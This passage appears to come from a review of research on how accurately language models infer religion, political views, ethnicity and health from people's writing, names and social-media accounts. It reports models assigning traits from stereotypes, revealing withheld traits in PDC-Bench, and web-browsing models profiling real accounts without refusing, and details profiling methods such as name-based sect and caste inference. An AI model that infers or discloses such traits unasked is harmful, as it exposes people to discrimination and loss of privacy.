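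Claude gave a definite answer for 75% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer for 76% to 99%. Pagan and colleagues left out a model's accuracy where it answered fewer than 20% of posts, because the posts it answered were not a fair sample. This test cannot show whether a model declined because the post contained too little evidence or because its developer trained it not to guess such attributes.

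All these results come from single short posts. Ninety-two characters is about 15 words, and more than half of the posts contained a link. The models were never given an author's ten posts together, or years of their tweets, so the test is good evidence only that one ordinary post rarely reveals much about its author.

### Able to guess and inclined to guess

A model can be good at inferring traits and decline to do it, or bad at it and guess anyway. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, measured how readily models guess when there is nothing to go on. They took 212 everyday questions about subjects such as health, money and travel, without names or other signs of who was asking. They then had 18 models infer the asker's gender, race, income, education and whether they lived in a city. Each attribute had two options, such as "Black" and "White". The main measure is the response rate:

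response rate for an attribute = questions for which the model names a value ÷ all questions

Nobody recorded who had written the questions, so the test has no accuracy score. Panda and colleagues consider a response rate of zero ideal, since the questions contain no evidence of the writer's traits. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 had response rates close to 100% for all five traits, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Model size did not explain the differences, and some models had low response rates only for certain traits. Qwen2.5-72B rarely named a race or gender but assigned an education level for more than 95% of the questions.

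When models guessed, they mostly described a White, well-educated, well-off city dweller, usually a man. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed a gender for 99% of the 212 askers, classing 157 (74%) as men and 53 (25%) as women. When asked who would want to know what to do before a cruise, one model answered that it was a White woman, giving as its reasons that she was planning ahead and that cruise passengers are usually White.

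DAIQ's prompt tells the model to guess, which weakens DAIQ as a test of whether models are inclined to infer traits. The prompt asks for the best option in each category and does not offer "unknown". When Panda and colleagues added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, though some about education remained. The original response rates therefore partly measure how readily a model follows a bad instruction, and don't show how often it would assign a trait to a user unprompted.

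Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested models in a setting closer to ordinary use. They gave 12 models three facts about an invented user, typically a job and a hobby or two, and asked them to do tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate model checked every statement about the user against the three facts. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of statements went beyond the evidence. On average, 31% of all statements had no basis and 10.5% relied on a stereotype.

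Some unsupported statements were unavoidable, since nobody can describe an unseen apartment without making things up. The rate was 59% for the most imaginative tasks and 27% for the most concrete. A statement counted as unsupported even if it happened to match the user's hidden profile, so the figures measure how often models made assumptions, not how often those assumptions were wrong. Most of the profile covered matters such as hobbies, diet and living situation, and the rate for protected traits could be quite different. GPT-5 had been the most cautious model in DAIQ, but GPT-5.5 still made unsupported statements 38.5% of the time. Training a model to decline direct questions about a trait may do little to stop it from making assumptions during other tasks.

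### Clues that work only together

*QuasiLeak-Bench* tests whether a program can find the words that reveal a trait. Its 5,000 synthetic messages contain groups of two to four weak cues that together reveal a trait. In one example, a guest asks an accommodation provider about carbohydrate counts, a fridge that stays cold and a juice box by the bed. Each request could have many explanations, but together they suggest diabetes.

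To build these groups, the researchers had a model rate how strongly the cues pointed to the trait, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (certain). Each cue had to score below 0.45 on its own, and the group had to score at least 0.50. The two limits are close, so some groups may reveal only a little more than their strongest cue.

A program gets full marks if it finds every group of cues that reveals something the sender wants to hide, marks all the cues in each group and names the trait, without false alarms. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and works like an F1 score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.4, and the best model small enough to run on a sender's own computer scored 24.2. On a sample of 200 messages, four of the researchers, acting as reviewers, scored 23.0, compared with 60.1 for Claude Opus 5. When they could see Claude's suggestions, the reviewers scored 53.7.

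Marking the exact cues is harder than guessing the trait, and models had an advantage because they helped write the messages. The reviewers' low score is still a reason to be cautious about human labels. If people overlook most combinations of weak cues, a test that relies on their labels will miss many traits that a strong model could infer. The eight attributes in *QuasiLeak-Bench* include health and nationality, but not religion.

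Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026), in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, tested what models reveal about a person whose traits they have been given. They gave 11 models a profile and a limit on how specific the answer could be, such as naming the person's country but not their state or city. GPT-4o judged that 10% of the answers broke the limit. Of these, 62% were more specific than allowed but did not give the exact value, for example naming California for someone from San Francisco.

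Most violations revealed the trait without naming it, so a search for the exact value and its other names missed 81.5% of them. For example, one model was told not to mention a person's occupation but wrote that they designed individualised education programmes, which identifies a special-education teacher. Race and ethnicity were an exception, because 87% of those violations used the exact term. A researcher who removes explicit disclosures by searching for words will probably miss passages that reveal a trait indirectly, and may then conclude that a model inferred a trait when it had read it in the text.

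PDC-Bench also provides evidence about models' inclination to reveal traits. Some tasks involved hiring, credit, housing and similar decisions and did not require knowing the person's age, race or ethnicity. The models revealed the trait in 24% of their answers to these tasks, and in 36% of hiring recommendations.

### Screening a whole population

A model's precision, the share of people it labels as having a trait who do have it, falls as the trait gets rarer. Even a model that did well in a test can therefore be wrong about most of the people it labels when someone applies it to everyone. Suppose that 1% of a population of 1,000,000 has a trait, and that a model correctly labels 90% of them (its recall) and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). It would label 9,000 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly, a precision of about 15%.

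| | Has the trait | Lacks the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the person | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Model does not | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 people the model labels as having the trait, 9,000 have it, so its precision is about 15%. In a test with equal numbers of people with and without the trait, the same model would reach 95% precision, and a developer could truthfully quote that figure.

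The labels are still informative, since a person with the label is about 15 times as likely to have the trait as a random member of the population. Better recall would raise precision only slightly, to 17% if the model found all 10,000 people with the trait. To make even half the labels correct, the model would have to wrongly label fewer than one in 110 of the people without the trait.

Anyone who claims that a model can infer a trait accurately should therefore report:

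- how many people with and without the trait were in the test, and where their labels came from
- how much text the model read per person, and what happened to passages that stated the trait
- the majority baseline in the test, and the base rate in the population where someone would use the model
- recall and precision for each group, along with the false-positive rate
- the share of people for whom the model gave an answer, and how the score treats the others
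- the version of the model, the prompt, and whether the texts are older than the end of its training data

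## How accurately models infer religion

There is little direct evidence on how well language models infer religion. The Reddit study, SynthPAI and *QuasiLeak-Bench* all leave it out. Hinds and Joinson reviewed 327 older studies, and only 8 covered it. Zaman and Garimella tested it on people's own chats and searches, but with only 212 participants, all from India. The remaining evidence is less direct and comes from older classifiers, fictional people invented by models, votes in online debates, and names.

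### Twitter classifiers in 2014

Chen, Weber and Okulicz-Kozaryn (2014), in *U.S. Religious Landscape on Twitter*, trained classifiers to recognise six groups of American Twitter users. They labelled users by their bios, the short self-descriptions on their profiles. For each group, one classifier used the words and two-word phrases in people's tweets, and another used the accounts people followed. Each test had equal numbers of people from the group and people whose bios mentioned none of the six. The data contained only 204 Hindus, so the researchers cut the other groups to the same size.

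| Group | F1 from tweets | Correct from tweets | F1 from accounts followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheists | 0.77 | 76% | 0.81 |
| Jews | 0.72 | 71% | 0.76 |
| Christians | 0.72 | 72% | 0.75 |
| Buddhists | 0.70 | 68% | 0.79 |
| Muslims | 0.69 | 70% | 0.82 |
| Hindus | 0.66 | 66% | 0.72 |

The average F1 was 0.71 from tweets and 0.77 from the accounts people followed. F1 is misleading here, because labelling everybody a Hindu would score 0.67 in the Hindu test, slightly more than the trained classifier scored. The share of correct answers, calculated from the reported precision and recall, ranged from 66% to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

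These classifiers mostly learned to recognise people who talk about religion in public. Most Americans are Christian, but only 1.3% of randomly chosen American profiles said the user was, so the comparison group must have included many Christians who didn't mention it. The words that best distinguished declared Christians included "Jesus", "Bible" and "church", and Chen and colleagues did not remove tweets that stated the writer's religion. The classifiers would probably have missed someone who goes to Mass every week but tweets about football.

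Muslims were among the hardest to recognise from their tweets but the easiest from the accounts they followed, which included well-known Muslim scholars and organisations. The accounts people follow can reveal their religion even if they don't tweet about it. After adjusting for the size of each group, users were on average 646 times as likely to follow someone who shared their declared religion as someone who had declared a different one.

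Some of the labels were also wrong. When the researchers checked 200 bios from each group, they found that 91% of the labels were right on average, but only 78% of the labels for Jews were. Most of the bios wrongly labelled as Jewish expressed hostility towards Jews. Another read "my boss is a Jewish Carpenter", which is a Christian joke about Jesus.

None of these classifiers would have been much use for finding members of a small minority. The Muslim classifier correctly identified 65% of Muslims from their tweets, but it also labelled about 25% of the comparison group as Muslim. If 1% of users were Muslim, fewer than 3% of the people it labelled as Muslim would actually be Muslim.

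### Chats and searches from India

Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories, and a longer survey that asked about religion, for 212 of the Indian participants in their ChatGPT study. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to infer each person's religion from one source at a time. The model could not abstain and had to choose "Hindu", "Muslim", "Christian" or "other", so an atheist could only count as "other".

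| What the model read | Weighted F1 for religion |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | 0.71 |
| YouTube viewing history | 0.72 |
| Google searches | 0.75 |
| YouTube searches | 0.83 |

To interpret these scores, we need to know how many of the 212 belonged to each religion. The appendix gives counts for age and gender but not for religion, so the majority baseline can only be estimated. About 80% of India's population is Hindu. If the same was true of the participants, a program that always answered "Hindu" would have a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for Hindus, for an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 for every other group would be 0. The weighted average would be:

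0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.71

That is the same score the model got from people's chats. But the estimate depends heavily on the share of participants who were Hindu. The baseline would be 0.64 if the share were 75% and 0.78 if it were 85%. The group did not represent India's population, since 174 of the 212 participants were men, and its religious mix may also have been unusual.

There is therefore no good evidence that the model inferred religion from these chats more accurately than if it had given the same answer every time. As with the religiosity scores in the study by Pagan and colleagues, recall for each group is needed to tell whether the model detected any sign of religion.

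The result for YouTube searches is more convincing, because always answering "Hindu" would score 0.83 only if about 88% of the participants were Hindu. But the comparison between chats and searches isn't quite fair. Zaman and Garimella describe removing self-disclosures from the chats but not from the search histories, so searches that revealed a person's religion may have remained.

The scores are also not very stable. An earlier version of the paper reported scores 0.08 or 0.09 higher for all four sources, including 0.79 for chats and 0.92 for YouTube searches. That change is larger than the gap between chats and Google searches in the current version. The study included only 212 people, perhaps 40 of them not Hindu, so a few different answers can noticeably change a score.

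According to Zaman and Garimella, the model often relied on cues that were not religious, such as whether someone searched for Pakistani or Indian television dramas and whether they typed in Urdu or Hindi script. These cues are reasonable in India, where Urdu is more common among Muslims, but the model could easily misclassify a Hindu who loves Pakistani dramas. The model mostly failed on people whose searches were all about technology or global topics, which contained no local cues.

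Chats may have scored lower because religion seldom comes up in them. In the full study, which covered Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, a model classified about 1% of messages as containing personal information about religion. That figure is probably too high, because the model was instructed to assume that whatever users asked about concerned themselves. A student who wanted help with an essay on Hinduism could have been counted as disclosing a religion.

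### The people the model misread

For the larger group in all four countries, Zaman and Garimella asked the model to explain its guesses about country, gender and age, and read 600 of the explanations. They found four stereotypes:

- technical subjects suggest a man
- technical skill suggests someone in a Western country
- fluent English suggests an American
- an interest in current software and careers suggests someone young

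None of these concerns religion. A model's explanations are also weak evidence of how it reached an answer, but the errors are consistent with them. The model classed 165 of the 360 women as men and only 56 of the 697 men as women. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group, and some of its explanations treated their use of modern software as evidence of youth.

The model also placed about 50 of the 206 Nigerians and about 90 of the 190 Pakistanis in the wrong country. It named the United States or Britain only 113 times across participants from all four countries, so it can't have taken all of these roughly 140 people for Americans or Britons, though Zaman and Garimella describe the errors that way. Its precision for India was 0.88, so it labelled about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian.

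Mistakes about country could easily lead to mistakes about religion. Pakistan is overwhelmingly Muslim, India is mostly Hindu and the United States is mostly Christian, so a model that relied on country to infer religion would tend to guess wrong for a Pakistani it had placed in India or the United States. Nobody can check this with the published results, because the religion test covered only people in India.

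The model can quickly identify people who fit the stereotypes, which is a problem for them too. When it correctly inferred a participant's country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of their history, the smallest amount tested, to settle on the right answer. Age typically took 70%, and the final weighted F1 for age was only 0.51, compared with 0.48 for a conventional classifier trained on features of the messages.

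### Default guesses

When a text contains few cues, a model has to rely on defaults. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, looked for these defaults by having four models invent people and their attributes, including religion. The prompts gave a gender, a race or a generation, either directly or through a name. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-70B and Command R+, all now much less capable than the best available models.

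When names were the only hint, the invented people were mostly Christian or religiously unaffiliated. For names that suggested no particular race, GPT-4o mini made 62% of the people Christian and 38% unaffiliated, with no Hindus, Jews, Muslims or Buddhists. It also made 86% of the people with women's names Christian, compared with 54% of those with men's names.

When the prompt used names associated with a race, all four models made 72% to 82% of the people with White names Jewish and 40% to 50% of those with Black names Muslim. But when the prompt stated that the person was White or Black, GPT-4o mini made every one of them Christian. Of 50 people described as Asian, it made 49 Buddhist and none Hindu. The share of Jewish people among those with White names may have been so high because many of the names chosen are common among American Jews.

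Age had an equally crude effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled every baby boomer Christian and everyone from a later generation unaffiliated. Baby boomers are in fact more likely to be Christian than younger people are, but guessing from age alone would misclassify every churchgoer from a later generation, along with every baby boomer who is an atheist.

Wang and colleagues did not give the models text written by real people, so their percentages don't measure how often models infer religion wrongly. The results do suggest whom models might mislabel. If a model answers "Christian" whenever it is unsure, it will mislabel Muslims, Hindus and others whose writing rarely mentions religion.

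### Predicting what people believe

A model could also try to predict a person's religious beliefs without naming their religion. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Zero-Shot Belief Inference in Large Language Models*, used records from Debate.org, a website where people debated set propositions and others voted for the side they agreed with. The researchers turned 5,712 users' votes into statements such as "I disagree with the following: There is a god." They gave nine open-weight models the oldest 80% of each user's statements and asked them to predict whether the user agreed with the propositions in the rest. To stop the models from copying an answer, the researchers removed earlier statements that closely resembled one in the test.

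The models did better on religion than on any of the other 22 subjects. The table shows their macro F1 on 4,540 religious propositions, first averaged across the nine models and then with the nine voting on each answer. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| What the models knew about the user | Average of nine models | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Profile | 0.63 | 0.68 |
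| Earlier opinions | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Profile and earlier opinions | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The profile could include the user's religious outlook, such as "Agnostic", so much of the gain from profiles may come from models reading a stated religion and inferring which beliefs usually go with it. The row for earlier opinions is closer to trait inference, although some of those opinions were about God and the models never saw anything the users had written in their own words.

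Even with both kinds of information, the models were often wrong. Votes on a debating site are an imperfect record of belief, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might well do better. But people who share a religion also disagree about doctrine, so someone who correctly guesses that a writer is Catholic still doesn't know whether the writer believes in hell.

### What a name gives away

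In some countries, a name can reveal a person's religious community. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested this in Lebanon, where the voter file records each voter's religious sect. Dasanaike gave language models the names and regions of 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects and asked them to choose each voter's sect. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 66.5% of the voters, and five other models were right for between 45% and 56%. Choosing the same sect every time would be right for 14%.

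| Sect | Gemini 3.0 Flash, share identified |
|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.2% |
| Shia | 85.8% |
| Sunni | 77.4% |
| Maronite | 72.6% |
| Druze | 55.4% |
| Greek Orthodox | 43.2% |
| Greek Catholic | 34.2% |

The differences in accuracy follow naming customs. Armenian names are distinctive, but Greek Orthodox and Greek Catholic families share many names, so names alone can't always distinguish them. Region also helped indicate a person's sect, because some sects are concentrated in particular areas. An answer counts as correct if it matches the sect in which the state has registered the person, who may no longer believe or practise.

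Dasanaike also built a conventional statistical method from the voter file, using how often names and regions occur in each sect. Given the same regions, it was right for about 63% of voters. Gemini did slightly better without any labelled Lebanese names, and it probably had not memorised the answers, since the file is not readily available online. Someone without the government's records can therefore now sort a list of Lebanese names by sect about as accurately as this method does.

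Dasanaike had no record of each Indian voter's religion and instead compared the models' totals with the census. Gemini's guesses from names on the electoral rolls added up to 80.2% Hindu and 13.9% Muslim, compared with 79.8% and 14.2% in the census. Its average error across all religions was 0.3 percentage points. Qwen3.5-Plus was less accurate, putting the Hindu share at 65.6% and assigning 16.7% of voters to "other", a category that covers 0.9% of the population.

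Matching totals don't prove that the individual guesses were right, because errors can cancel out. If a model labelled 30 Muslims as Hindus and 30 Hindus as Muslims, both totals would still be correct, but 60 people would have the wrong label. Totals can still reveal some errors. Gemini classed 0.2% of voters as Buddhist, but the census share is 0.7%. If that share holds among voters, Gemini identified at most two in seven Buddhist voters. Many Indian Buddhists come from families that converted from Hinduism in the twentieth century, and they may have kept names that look Hindu.

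Many Indian surnames also indicate caste. Zaman and Garimella recorded their participants' caste but decided not to test whether the model could infer it, because they feared legitimising caste profiling. Dasanaike tested it with equal numbers of people from four official categories, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini was right for 75.3% of people in land records from Bihar, where names often include a caste surname, and for 57.7% of village heads in Rajasthan, where names often don't include one.

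In Lebanon and India, names look like a much stronger cue to religion than ordinary prose, but none of these studies compared the two for the same people. The two can also be hard to separate, because chat histories contain many draft emails, job applications and CVs with people's names in them. Zaman and Garimella's filter checked for statements such as "I am Christian", so a letter signed with a recognisably Muslim or Sikh name could have passed through it. Repeating the religion test with all names removed would show how much of the score depended on them.

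## How accurately models infer political views and other traits

Political views are easier to test than religion, at least in the United States, where most studies cover only which of two parties a person supports. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on posts by about 5,500 people, asking whether each writer was closer to the Republicans or the Democrats.

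The first group was 3,511 users of Debate.org, the debating website that Malone and colleagues used to predict religious beliefs. On their profiles, 1,776 of these users identified as Republicans and 1,735 as Democrats. Together they posted 22,265 arguments from 2007 to 2018, in debates on politics and 22 other subjects.

Reddit profiles don't name a party, so the researchers labelled the second group by where people posted. In September 2024 they collected comments from two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They dropped users whose comments had more downvotes than upvotes on average, and picked 1,000 of the remaining users from each forum. They then collected up to 100 of each person's recent comments from the rest of Reddit and joined that person's comments from the same forum into one text. This left 1,992 people with about 23 texts each.

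To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two partisan forums and guessed each writer's side. They were right 85% of the time on average. So users a partisan forum approves of tend to write like its supporters, but nobody asked any of the 1,992 users which party they supported.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, with no option to say "unknown". Because the two parties were almost equally represented, random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.50. From single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.62 and 0.53. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts where it was least confident, but scored above 0.80 where it was most confident.

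### Combining guesses from several texts

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of turning guesses about single texts into one guess about a person. In this invented example, a model has read five texts by the same writer:

| Subject of the text | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | Republican | 2 |
| Pickup trucks | Republican | 2 |
| American football | Republican | 1 |
| Baking | Democratic | 1 |
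| Health insurance | Democratic | 5 |

A majority vote counts every text equally. Three of the five guesses are Republican, so the answer is Republican.

A confidence-weighted average counts each Republican guess as 1 and each Democratic guess as 0, and weights each guess by its confidence. The Republican guesses have a total weight of 5, and all five guesses together have a weight of 11, so the average is 5 ÷ 11, or 0.45. This rounds down to 0, so the answer is Democratic.

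The third method keeps only the texts with the highest confidence and takes a majority vote among them. Here only the text about health insurance remains, so the answer is again Democratic. The last two methods can also disagree. If the model had given the football text a confidence of 3, the weighted average would be 7 ÷ 13, or 0.54, which would change that method's answer to Republican, while the third method would still answer Democratic.

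Using only the texts with the most confident predictions gave the best score in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, website and type of text. The table shows GPT-4o's macro F1. "General" texts are from any category except politics.

| What GPT-4o's answer was based on | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One general text | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| All of a person's general texts, weighted by confidence | 0.68 | 0.77 |
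| Their most confident general texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| The same, after stricter removal of political texts | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Their most confident political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The third method ignores most of what a person wrote. On average, it used 1.6 of 5.4 general texts on Debate.org and 2.4 of 21 on Reddit. A long posting history therefore helps someone who wants to profile people mainly because it is more likely to contain one or two revealing passages. Because the method relies on so few texts, one confident but wrong prediction can determine the answer.

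### How political the "general" texts were

Many of the texts behind the Reddit score of 0.80, the study's most striking result, were probably political. GPT-4o sorted the forums by their descriptions, and any forum it did not class as politics counted as general. The general forums included r/FOXNEWS, r/MarchAgainstNazis, r/Anarcho_Capitalism and r/climateskeptics. The method that relies on the most confident guesses would tend to pick out texts from forums like these. The comments were also probably written shortly before the 2024 presidential election, when politics came up in forums on many other subjects.

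Lee and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to find political texts and removing the ones it flagged from the general texts. They developed the classifier on half of the users and repeated the test on the other half. GPT-4o's Reddit score fell to 0.72, and Llama's was 0.75. These scores may still be too high for text without politics, because the classifier was not very good at recognising political texts on Reddit, where its macro F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.80 on Debate.org.

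The researchers also trained conventional classifiers on part of the data and compared them with GPT-4o on the rest. With majority voting, the best classifier scored 0.60 on general texts from Debate.org and 0.62 on those from Reddit, while GPT-4o scored 0.63 and 0.64. Using GPT-4o's confidence ratings raised its scores to 0.65 and 0.69, which widened its lead. Lee and colleagues did not do the same for the conventional classifiers because, they said, these produce no confidence scores. But logistic regression, one of the methods they used, does compute a probability for each answer, so the comparison was somewhat unfair. GPT-4o's advantage was modest, but it needed no labelled examples.

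GPT-4o's best Reddit score in this comparison was 0.69, well below the 0.80 in the main test. The most likely reason is that the comparison split each person's texts into five parts and tested one part at a time, so the model had fewer texts per person.

### Revealing subjects and words

On Debate.org, posts about religion revealed a writer's party almost as well as posts about politics. GPT-4o scored 0.74 on religion, 0.75 on politics, 0.70 on science and 0.69 on health. Posts about sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. The most revealing subjects were mostly the same for both models and on both websites, so the pattern seems to come from the subjects themselves. Subjects were more revealing if people discussed them in language similar to that of politics, or if the same users also took part in political debates.

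The result for religion comes from Debate.org, where people argue for or against a proposition, and an argument about religion can easily turn into one about abortion or what schools should teach. The result therefore does not mean that a passing mention of church reveals how someone votes.

To find which words signaled political views, Lee and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts in which a word appeared. The average was low for words such as "foods", "space" and "car", and high for "tax", "abortion" and "climate". It was also high for some words that are not political in themselves, including "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Guesses were more accurate for texts that contained high-confidence words.

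Some of these words were cues in themselves. Democrats mentioned "Taylor Swift" and the electric-car maker "Rivian" much more often than Republicans did. But both groups used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so the model could not have inferred a writer's party from those words alone. It must have used what people wrote about these topics. Guessing that someone who argues for a higher minimum wage is a Democrat requires little more than knowing what the parties stand for.

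### Who was left out of the test

Everyone in the study supported one of the two parties, or at least posted as if they did. In the survey panel that Pagan and colleagues used, 34% of people chose neither party. If a model like the one in the Reddit test identified 80% of each party's supporters correctly and split the people who chose neither party evenly, it would label about 436 of 1,000 people with the panel's mix as Republican. Only 179 of those 436, or 41%, would have called themselves Republicans. Some of the others would lean Republican without saying so, but many would not.

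The Reddit users were also unusually easy to classify because they had commented in a partisan forum and other partisans had approved of what they wrote. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed with how popular a user's comments were, but that comparison did not include people who never post about politics. They acknowledge that the people in both groups they studied were more willing than average to reveal their politics.

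A person's choice of forums is a strong cue to their politics. Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, found 6,118 users who had written something like "I'm a registered democrat" or "I'm a republican". They predicted each user's party from how often the user posted in each of the 10,000 most popular forums, without reading any posts. A simple statistical formula reached an AUC above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o's inferences from people's comments may likewise have depended partly on which subjects people discussed, rather than only on how they wrote about them.

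The signal can disappear with less text, as it did when Pagan and colleagues gave Claude one short post at a time. Lee and colleagues tested two models from 2024, however, and current models would probably do better on the same texts.

### Looking up real Twitter accounts

In the tests so far, researchers collected the texts and gave them to the model. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models with web access only a Twitter username and had them find everything else themselves. The study used 1,384 accounts whose owners had reported their political orientation in a 2018 survey. The largest group of participants lived in Britain, and fewer than a fifth lived in the United States.

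GPT-4o correctly inferred the political orientation of 59% of these people, and OpenAI's o3 did so for 42%. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. But the survey had offered five answers, from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", and the researchers merged the middle three into "moderate". They do not report how many people were in that group. If more than 59% were, always answering "moderate" would have beaten GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also significantly worse at recognising conservatives than liberals or moderates.

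GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 34% to 59%, depending on the prompt and on whether the model received a username or a link to the profile. The researchers' main result comes from the version that worked best overall on these same accounts, so it looks slightly better than it would on new ones.

It is also unclear how much the models relied on people's tweets. Alizadeh and colleagues also created 48 fake accounts, each with a liberal or conservative persona, and Twitter suspended 21 of them. Only the name and profile picture were visible for a suspended account, yet the models still answered, and they were about as accurate on politics as they were for active accounts. With the version of the prompt used in the main results, all three models tested on the fake accounts were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Some of the tweets were clearly political, such as a conservative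 persona's "Pro-faith, pro-family, pro-freedom", so a model that had read them all should have done better.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that people could use these models for profiling than that the profiles would be accurate. Nobody had to collect any posts, and GPT-4o, o3 and a web-browsing version of Llama never refused.

### Countries with more than two parties

Most democracies have more than two significant parties. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022), which presents a collection of tweets labelled by Polish party, calls prediction far more challenging with several parties than with two, and says researchers have neglected the multi-party case. The researchers based their labels on likes, as the best available sign of support, because people also follow politicians they oppose and share posts to criticise them.

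An Italian study shows how an average can hide poor results for some parties. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) tested a trained program on 34 Italian members of the European Parliament, using 200 tweets from each. The program's micro F1 was 0.82, which in a task like this is the share of correct answers, or 28 of the 34. Its macro F1 was only 0.65, so it must have done much worse on some parties than on others. The researchers expected politicians to be easier to classify than ordinary users.

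Language models may also infer people's political views from their party's reputation. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compared a model's left–right scores for Swiss members of parliament with their voting records. The scores matched well for the small centre parties, but the model generally placed the Greens further left than their voting records. The Greens are reputed to be left of the Social Democrats, although in the period studied they had often voted closer to the centre to win allies.

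None of these three studies measured how well a language model infers the party of ordinary voters. Zaman and Garimella included voting preference in their small Indian sample, but there seems to be no larger test in a multi-party country. The American results are a poor substitute, because a model that can tell a Democrat from a Republican may not be able to tell a Green from a Social Democrat.

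### Ethnicity

The best evidence on ethnicity comes from names. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) used voter files from Florida and North Carolina, which record the race people gave when they registered. The best language model correctly classified 84.7% of voters in samples with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The standard statistical method, which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their area, correctly classified 68.2%. That method tends to misclassify minority voters in wealthy neighbourhoods as White, and the language models made this mistake less often.

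The models were probably not just recalling the voter files. In later work, Dasanaike found that accuracy held up for people who registered after the models' training data ended, and for invented names. But the test samples were balanced across groups, so the answers for smaller groups would be less reliable across a whole voter file.

There is much less evidence about what writing adds. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave GPT-5 increasing amounts of information about 263 American users of X, formerly Twitter. It identified their race correctly in 69% of cases from their names, 72% with their short bios added, 77% with one tweet and 80% with three. Always answering "White" would have been right for 34%. Taken at face value, adding three tweets to the names and bios increased the number of people identified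 correctly by about 21.

That gain may not apply to people in general. Annotators judged each person's race mainly from selfies, supported by statements such as "Latina mom" and cultural references in the text. They left out anyone they were unsure about. The model could therefore use some of the same clues as the annotators. Yang and colleagues also did not test the tweets without the names.

Pagan and colleagues tested Claude on text alone and compared its guesses with self-reported race. Claude did no better than the majority baseline, but it saw only single short posts. These studies do not show how well a model would infer ethnicity from years of someone's writing.

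### What simple classifiers recover

*Hidden Signals in Language*, the April 2026 study of Reddit comments, took its labels from the PANDORA dataset, whose users had stated their own traits. The study measures success by "lift", the classifier's macro F1 minus the macro F1 from always giving the most common answer. Its simple classifiers did best at recognising women (average lift 0.25), people from the United States (0.25) and people under 25 (0.24). They did slightly worse on four personality traits, such as introversion, with average lifts between 0.20 and 0.23.

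These figures are less impressive than they sound. If a test has equal numbers of men and women, always answering "man" gives an F1 of 0.67 for men and 0 for women, for a macro F1 of 0.33. Tossing a coin gives 0.50, a lift of 0.17. A lift of 0.25 would mean a macro F1 of 0.58, which is 0.08 above the coin toss. The same lift would be more impressive in a less balanced test, but the averages combine tests with different proportions.

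The study also tested only combinations of forum and trait that had looked promising in earlier runs, which raises the averages. It does not describe how it divided the comments between training and testing. If comments by the same person were in both, a classifier could have learned to recognise that person's habits or favourite subjects instead of signs of the trait. Some comments also stated the trait directly, for example "I'm a single male".

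The results suggest that even simple programs can find weak traces of gender, age and nationality in short comments. The study had no labels for ethnicity, sexual orientation, health or disability, so its results don't cover those traits.

### Sexual orientation, health and disability

No sound test appears to have measured how accurately language models infer sexual orientation from real people's writing. Kosinski and colleagues predicted it from Facebook Likes in 2013, but text gives a model different cues. The lack of a test is not evidence that models can't do it. Such a test would need people willing to share their orientation and their writing with researchers, and its results could help others expose people who had kept their orientation private.

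The evidence on health is mostly indirect. *QuasiLeak-Bench* includes health, but its messages are synthetic, and its overall score also covers seven other attributes. Neither Pagan and colleagues nor Alizadeh and colleagues tested how accurately models infer health or disability.

The highest lift in *Hidden Signals in Language*, 0.44, was for inferring whether people writing on r/bipolar, a forum about bipolar disorder, were under 25, so it doesn't measure how well models infer health conditions. Someone looking for people with the disorder could start with a list of the forum's posters, without using a language model, though the list would probably include parents and partners. A useful test of health inference would need writing from people who had told researchers about their condition but never mentioned it in the text.

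## From single guesses to whole profiles

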